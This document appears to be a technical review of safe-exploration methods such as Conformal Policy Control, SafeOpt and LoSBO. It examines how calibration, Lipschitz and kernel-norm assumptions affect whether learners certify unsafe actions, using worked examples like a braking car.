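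The theorem assumes that the first policy is within the tolerance, that losses are bounded, that each policy gives some probability to every action the others might take, and that the contexts always come from the same distribution. It also requires the exact weights over all orders of the data. In practice, Prinster and colleagues treat all past policies as one mixture and estimate $w_{\max}$ from samples, and the proof does not cover either approximation. The theorem's assumptions are still easier to check than a norm bound on unknown dynamics, because most of them concern the learner's own policies.

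The agent can easily sample from the capped policy even when there are too many actions to list, as with sentences or proteins. It draws an action from the optimised policy, accepts it with probability $\min(1,\beta\pi_0/\pi_t)$, and draws again if it rejects it. With $\beta=0.5$ in the example, it accepts one draw in four.

### Results on text, data selection and sequence design

In the first experiment, on medical question answering, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers and GPT-4o split them into single claims. The method then had to delete doubtful claims so that the share of false ones among the rest stayed below a target. Over 25 random splits of the data, it met every target and kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. This supports the cautious-to-aggressive search but does not test the capped policy, because the method chose which claims to keep and no policy changed.

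The other experiments used the cap. In active learning on three datasets (robot arm kinematics, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use), the learner preferred the data points it was most uncertain about, which the constraint, by design, often forbade. CPC held the violation rate at its target of 0.2 while prediction errors fell. In some cases the errors ended up lower than without any control.

The biomolecular test used a synthetic stand-in for protein design, with sequences of 32 symbols from an alphabet of 32. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed the sequences and learned from the results. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. CPC held this rate to the chosen tolerance, and tolerances above 0.6 gave slightly better final sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. A tolerance of 0.6 is reasonable when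 a violation only wastes one trial, but not much can be inferred from this about settings where a violation injures someone.

A fourth test used a two-dimensional optimisation problem with a tolerance of 0.4. A standard constrained method broke the limit too often at all three of its settings. The same method with CPC stayed well below 0.4 and found solutions about as good or better.

CPC itself does not explore optimistically, since it has no model of the outcomes and gives no bonus for uncertainty. But it accepts any optimised policy, and two of the tests used exploratory ones. The active learner sought high uncertainty, and the optimiser in the fourth test sampled points according to their expected improvement. CPC can therefore be combined with an optimistic policy, and the cap then limits how often the learner takes the actions that policy favours. CPC has no equivalent of SafeOpt's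 expanders. It takes the largest cap that passes and never reserves part of its risk budget for the actions that would reveal most about safety.

### Rare actions and long episodes

Like the budget in a CMDP, the tolerance limits only the average risk. This average is also taken over possible records, so an unlucky record can lead to a policy whose risk exceeds the tolerance. Prinster and colleagues say that such a guarantee suits decisions about deploying a policy across a population better than decisions about a single action.

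The safe policy must also have tried the new actions, since reweighting cannot make up for missing data. To use CPC, the braking car would occasionally have to drive at speeds 5 and 6, and it would discover that 6 is dangerous by overrunning the limit. Unlike the pessimistic learner, CPC does not need to know $L$, but it allows a small rate of actual violations. That may be acceptable when a violation is an infeasible protein, but not when it is a collision.

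Even if none of the 400 runs led to a violation, the policy can change only by a limited amount. Suppose the runs' weights add up to 400, as they do on average. The imaginary run then contributes $w_{\max}/(400+w_{\max})$, which stays within 0.10 only if $w_{\max}$ is at most 44. If the safe policy takes an action once in a thousand runs, the new policy could take it in at most about 4% of runs until later rounds supply more data.

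For a robot, this limit would apply to a whole episode. Treating the starting state as the context and the full sequence of actions as a single action cancels the dynamics from the ratio, so the learner still needs no model of them. But the ratios of all the steps multiply, so a limit of 44 over 50 steps allows an average ratio of 1.08 per step, which is almost no change of behaviour. Applying the limit to each step separately would avoid the product, but every state the robot passes through would then count as a context, and a new policy changes which states those are. This would violate the theorem's assumption of stable contexts, and correcting for it would require the ratios between state distributions that CPC was designed to avoid.

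None of the published tests involves controlling a physical system over time. The robot arm data are used for regression, and in each design task only the finished sequence is evaluated. SOOPER's safe policy prior still fits a moving machine better, because its switch depends on the cost accumulated during the episode, though this requires a learned dynamics model.

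## Whether uncertainty estimates hold away from the data

SOOPER's switch protects the machine only if the model's error bars are right at the inputs the learner is about to try. Every other method in this report that uses a learned dynamics model to certify a policy before running it also needs error bars that are right at those inputs. The approaches differ mainly on whether a learner can have such error bars, and the discussion is harder to follow because "calibrated" has two meanings.

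### Two meanings of "calibrated"

The safety proofs require *joint* calibration, as defined in the opening section, meaning that the error bars hold at every input and in every episode. Experiments usually measure *average* calibration, the share of test points whose outcomes fall inside the error bars. The conformal guarantee also holds only on average.

Good average calibration can hide severe miscalibration in one region. Suppose the braking car's stopping distances are noisy, and it has made 90% of its runs at speed 2 and 10% at speed 5. The model's error bars contain the outcome in 99% of the runs at speed 2 but only 9% of those at speed 5. The average is 90%, so they would pass as perfect 90% error bars in a test on randomly chosen runs. If the learner then drives only at speed 5, coverage drops to 9% because the inputs have shifted, even though the model and the road haven't changed.

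Even without a shift, average calibration is too weak to cover a whole episode. If the error bar at each step is right 95% of the time, independently of the other steps, the error bars for all 50 steps of an episode are right together only about 8% of the time.

The two meanings of calibration are easy to confuse. Wendl and colleagues define their set of plausible models by the joint requirement, then say that a recalibration method published by Volodymyr Kuleshov and colleagues in 2018 can achieve calibration in practice. Recalibration adjusts error bars until they match the errors on held-out data, so it provides calibration only on average.

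### Why safe data cannot confirm the assumption

The braking car's certificate depends on $L$, the most its stopping distance can rise for each extra metre per second. In its two measurements, the distance rises by 1.2 m between speeds 1 and 2. Suppose an engineer sets $L=2.3$, almost twice that rise and consistent with both measurements. The worst-case stopping distance at speed 6 is then $1.6+4\times2.3=10.8$ m, within the 11 m limit. The learner certifies speed 6 and drives at it because it gives the highest reward, but the car needs 14.4 m to stop.

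Smaller steps would have exposed the mistake. At speed 3 the car needs 3.6 m, a rise of 2.0 m, which is still consistent with $L=2.3$. At speed 4 it needs 6.4 m, a rise of 2.8 m, so the learner would discover that its constant was wrong before breaking the limit. It would then have to choose a new constant, and the steepest rise so far is too low whenever the curve keeps steepening. If the budget were 14 m, a car that moved up one speed at a time and always used the steepest rise so far would reach speed 5 safely. It would then predict at most 13.6 m at speed 6 but need 14.4 m, which exceeds the budget.

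Measurements at inputs certified as safe can therefore refute the assumption but not confirm it, because two systems can agree at all of those inputs and differ elsewhere. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reject methods that estimate a Lipschitz constant from data for the same reason, since the estimate requires measurements that must already be safe.

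The norm bound $B$ of a Gaussian process has this problem too. We can compute the norm of the smoothest function that passes through the data, but Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) point out in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that this is only a lower bound on the true function's norm. For the car's two measurements, with the kernel $e^{-(z-z')^2/2}$ and a prior guess of zero, the lower bound is 1.75. But with this kernel a function of norm $B$ cannot exceed $B$ anywhere, so a function that reaches 14.4 m at speed 6 has a norm of at least 14.4. If an engineer chose $B=5$, well above 1.75, the worst case at speed 6 would be about 5 m, and the learner would again certify that speed.

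### Gaussian processes with guessed constants

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) argues that engineers cannot at present supply $B$ from experience. Mathematicians have many descriptions of the norm, for instance as a kind of energy that penalises rapid variation, but none that lets engineers work out a value for $B$ from ordinary knowledge of a machine. A Lipschitz constant is easier to supply because it limits a rate of change, which engineers can get from physics or a detailed simulation.

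Most users have set the multiplier $\beta$ to a convenient constant such as 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a theoretically valid value. They tested $\beta=2$ on 100 random functions with norm 10. For each function they generated 10,000 datasets of 100 noisy measurements between 0 and 1, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel, and checked the error bars between −2 and 2. The function left its error bars somewhere in 27% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. Three quarters of the range they checked had no data, so this was largely a test of extrapolation. The valid formula adds a positive noise term to the norm, so it would have given a multiplier above 10.

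They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 such functions. The versions with a norm bound allowed a 1% chance of failure.

| Setting | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=2$ | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| $B=2.5$, too low | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| $B=10$, correct | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
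| $B=20$, too high | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| Lipschitz bound only | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

With $B=2.5$, a quarter of the correct bound, the violation rate averaged over functions is below the permitted 1%. On the worst function, however, more than one run in eight breaks the limit. Users don't know in advance which function they have, so the low average gives them little protection. A bound that is too large also causes problems, because doubling the correct value prevented more than two thirds of the runs from starting.

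These results are strong evidence against guessing the constants, because the setting was otherwise favourable, with one input, a correct kernel and a known Lipschitz constant. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that the heuristics have still worked on real robots. A user who can tolerate some failures can adjust $\beta$ until the failures stop, but safe exploration as defined in this report has no such tuning phase.

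The last row of the table is their own method, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO). It certifies a new input $x'$ from a measurement $y$ at $x$ if

$$y-E-L\,|x-x'|\ge h,$$

where $E$ bounds the noise and $h$ is the lowest value that counts as safe. This is the braking car's rule with a margin for noise. The Gaussian process now only decides where to measure within the certified set, so a wrong kernel or multiplier can slow learning but cannot make it unsafe. In the tests, the experimenters computed $L$ from the true function and added 10%, so the row shows how well the method works with a good constant and does not test a guessed one. Separating safety from exploration also has a theoretical cost. SafeOpt's proof that it finds the best reachable input no longer applies, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some unusual cases.

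### Estimating the constants from data

Practitioners usually fit the kernel to the data instead of guessing it. Its most important setting is the *length scale*, the distance over which the function's values stay similar. With few measurements, long and short length scales may fit the data almost equally well, and the best-fitting value can be too long. The error bars then widen too slowly away from the data.

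Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, keep a range of length scales that contains the true one with high probability, given the data and a prior distribution. They compute the error bar from the shortest length scale in the range and multiply it by

$$\gamma=\sqrt{\prod_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\vartheta_i''}{\vartheta_i'}},$$

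where $\vartheta_i'$ and $\vartheta_i''$ are the ends of the range for input $i$. A further term covers the difference between the mean predictions. If each length scale is known only to within a factor of 2, $\gamma$ is 1.4 for one input and about 1,450 for 21 inputs.

That factor is impractical, so Capone and colleagues left it out of their experiments and set the square of the multiplier to 2 for every method. A correct Gaussian error bar of that width would miss 16% of the time. On data from the Sarcos robot arm, which has 21 inputs, a standard Gaussian process trained on 850 points missed 98% of the time and their version missed 8%. A fully Bayesian version, which averages over many possible length scales, missed 76%. With 10,000 points, the standard version still missed 97% and theirs 1%. Noise may account for some of these misses, because their formula compares noisy outcomes with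 an error bar for the underlying function. On Boston house prices, their method's miss rate rose from 19% with 50 training points to 35% with 450.

The test points were chosen at random from the same data, so even these large improvements are in average calibration. A more relevant test used a simulated one-joint robot arm, only 10 data points, and a controller that reacted more strongly where the error bars were wide. Across 100 simulations, the robust version achieved the specified tracking error and the other two did not. The method's theorem assumes the unknown function is drawn from a Gaussian process whose length scales follow the chosen prior. Capone and colleagues found no direct equivalent for a fixed function with a bounded norm, the setting of most safety proofs in this report.

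In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) estimate the norm bound from measurements. Their algorithm generates many random functions that fit the measurements, computes each function's norm, and uses one of the largest as the estimate. By their theorem, the second-largest norm out of 64 is at least the true norm with probability 90%, at a confidence level of 99%. Raising the probability to 99% requires about 660 functions. As measurements accumulate, the random functions resemble the true one more closely and the estimate tightens. They tested the algorithm on simulated robots and a real inverted pendulum, and report better safety and performance than SafeOpt with a guessed norm.

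The theorem assumes that the true function's norm is drawn from the same distribution as the simulated norms. Each simulated function is a sum of bumps whose random heights stay within a chosen range. If that range is too small for the real system, the theorem does not apply, so choosing the range replaces choosing $B$. An earlier version, *PACSBO* (2024), required the simulated norms to exceed the true one on average. Either assumption may be easier to judge than a value of $B$, but measurements from the safe region cannot verify it.

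Wenzel and colleagues offer firmer theory for a different situation. They measure the function on finer and finer grids and track how the lower bound on its norm grows. For some kernels, though not the squared-exponential, theory describes how this growth levels off, so one can fit a curve to the bounds and estimate the norm from its limit. Suppose the squared lower bound is 60 at a grid spacing of 0.4, 80 at 0.2 and 90 at 0.1. The gap to 100 halves each time, so the estimated squared norm is 100 and the estimated norm is 10. The method needs noise-free measurements everywhere, all of them safe to take, and a function somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. It therefore suits a simulator or a demanding computation that one wants to approximate, but a robot that is still learning where it is safe cannot use it on its own measurements.

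### Ensembles and recalibration

An ensemble does not require a norm bound, but it relies on the networks disagreeing wherever they are wrong. Suppose every member of the braking car's ensemble is a straight line fitted to both measurements. The lines are then identical, so they all predict 6.4 m at speed 6, with an error of 8 m and no disagreement. Neural networks disagree more than this, but networks of the same design tend to extrapolate in similar ways, and a mistake they all share does not show up as disagreement.

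Recalibration does not solve this problem. Suppose the ensemble's error bars contain 60% of held-out outcomes, and widening them by a factor of 2.5 raises this to 90%. The factor describes how error relates to disagreement at familiar inputs. If the networks differ by only 0.5 m at speed 5 because they all roughly follow the straight line, the recalibrated error bar is ±1.25 m, but the error is about 4.8 m. A stricter test would hold out the fastest runs instead of random ones, so the model has to predict beyond its training data. That would catch some failures, but only for shifts no larger than those the learner has already made safely.

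The race-car tests of SOOPER and SBSRL in 2026 are indirect evidence on this question. SBSRL's costs rose when it ignored the disagreement between its networks, so that disagreement seems to help indicate danger. But the low costs in these tests do not establish that the error bars contained the true values, because the car may never have reached the inputs where the error bars were wrong.

### What optimism does with wrong error bars

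If the error bars are too narrow, an optimistic learner can get stuck on a worse option, as a greedy one can. In the two-route example, an error bar of only ±0.1 around route B's estimate of 0.3 would keep the robot on route A, at a loss of 0.3 on every trip.

If the error bars are too wide, the loss eventually stops. In the noisy version of the example, where B is the worse route, tripling the width of the error bars would make the robot give up on B after about 100 trips instead of 12. If only reward matters, it is therefore better to make the error bars too wide than too narrow.

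A safety limit makes both errors worse. If the error bars are too narrow, the learner can certify a harmful policy. If they are too wide, the certified set may never grow, and the learner never makes up for the wasted trials. This happened with $B=20$, where two thirds of SafeOpt runs never started. A learner that uses one multiplier for both exploration and safety cannot adjust its exploration without changing its safety margin. This is a good argument for separating the two, as LoSBO does, at least where someone can supply a reliable $L$.

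### Theory that tolerates an inaccurate model

Some theory on optimistic learning drops the requirement that the model be accurate everywhere. It covers problems where the next-state probabilities are approximately linear in known features of the state and action, so the learner can estimate a policy's value with a linear function of those features. Most optimistic algorithms with guarantees for these problems still require the linear formula to be nearly correct at *every* state and action.

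PC-PG, which Alekh Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs only a small *transfer error*. The learner fits linear value estimates to data from all its past policies, and the transfer error is their average error over the states and actions that a fixed comparison policy, typically the best policy, visits. If the estimates are wrong by 50 at a few state-action pairs that together make up one in 10,000 of the comparison policy's steps, and exact elsewhere, the average error is only 0.005, while the worst-case error would be the full 50.

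This tolerance came at a high price in data. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, PC-PG needs a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^{11}$. Zanette, Cheng and Agarwal (2021), in *Cautiously Optimistic Policy Optimization and Exploration with Linear Function Approximation*, reduced this to $1/\varepsilon^3$ with an algorithm called COPOE. Halving $\varepsilon$ then takes 8 times as much data instead of 2,048 times. COPOE made three main changes:

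- It adds an exploration bonus to the reward, as PC-PG does, but estimates each policy's value pessimistically in the problem with the bonus. The errors then all point in one direction, which saves samples.
- It recomputes the bonus only when the data have grown enough to matter. Over $N$ rounds with $d$ features, this happens about $d\ln N$ times instead of $N$ times.
- It reuses data from recent policies by reweighting them with ratios of action probabilities.

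The bound is still far from practical. It also grows like $1/(1-\gamma)^{13}$, which is $10^{26}$ for $\gamma=0.99$.

The result shows that optimism can work even when the model is badly wrong in places, provided a good policy rarely goes there. This is not enough for safety, because a certificate has to be right about the policy the learner is *about to run*. In the braking example, the comparison policy drives at speed 5, so an error at speed 6 adds nothing to the average, but the learner's next policy may well drive at 6. Zanette and colleagues also set the bonus for unfamiliar actions so high that trying one is always worth more than taking a familiar one, which would be dangerous under a safety limit.

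### What each approach assumes

| Approach | Main assumption | What fails if it is false | Could the learner notice in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process bounds (SafeOpt, ActSafe, SOOPER, SBSRL, SageDynX) | The kernel suits the system and $B$ is large enough | The learner certifies unsafe behaviour | Sometimes, if a safe measurement falls outside the error bars |
| Lipschitz bound (the braking car, LoSBO) | $L$ is at least the steepest slope, and the noise is bounded | The learner certifies unsafe behaviour | Sometimes, if it moves in small steps and the slope rises gradually |
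| Ensembles (large-scale versions of ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL) | The networks disagree wherever they are wrong | The error bars are too narrow at new inputs | Only if errors appear at safe inputs first |
| Density ratios (robust regression) | The data are independent, the ratio is accurate and the base distribution is wide enough | The error bars are too narrow on a new trajectory | Partly, by checking predictions on trajectories it has already run |
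| Conformal calibration (Conformal Policy Control) | The first policy meets the risk tolerance and the contexts keep the same distribution | The average risk exceeds the tolerance | No, it sees the higher risk only through extra violations |
| Cost critics without a dynamics model (ORAC, COX-Q) | The cost critic is accurate where the policy explores | Costs exceed the limit, especially early on | No, the critic learns from the violations |
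| Visit counts with a safe starting policy (OptPess-LP, DOPE) | The starting policy is safe and the system does not change | Even the first episode may be unsafe | No, if the starting policy itself is unsafe |
| Small transfer error (PC-PG, COPOE) | The linear fit is accurate on average where a good policy goes | The final policy may earn too little | Not applicable, because these methods have no safety limit |
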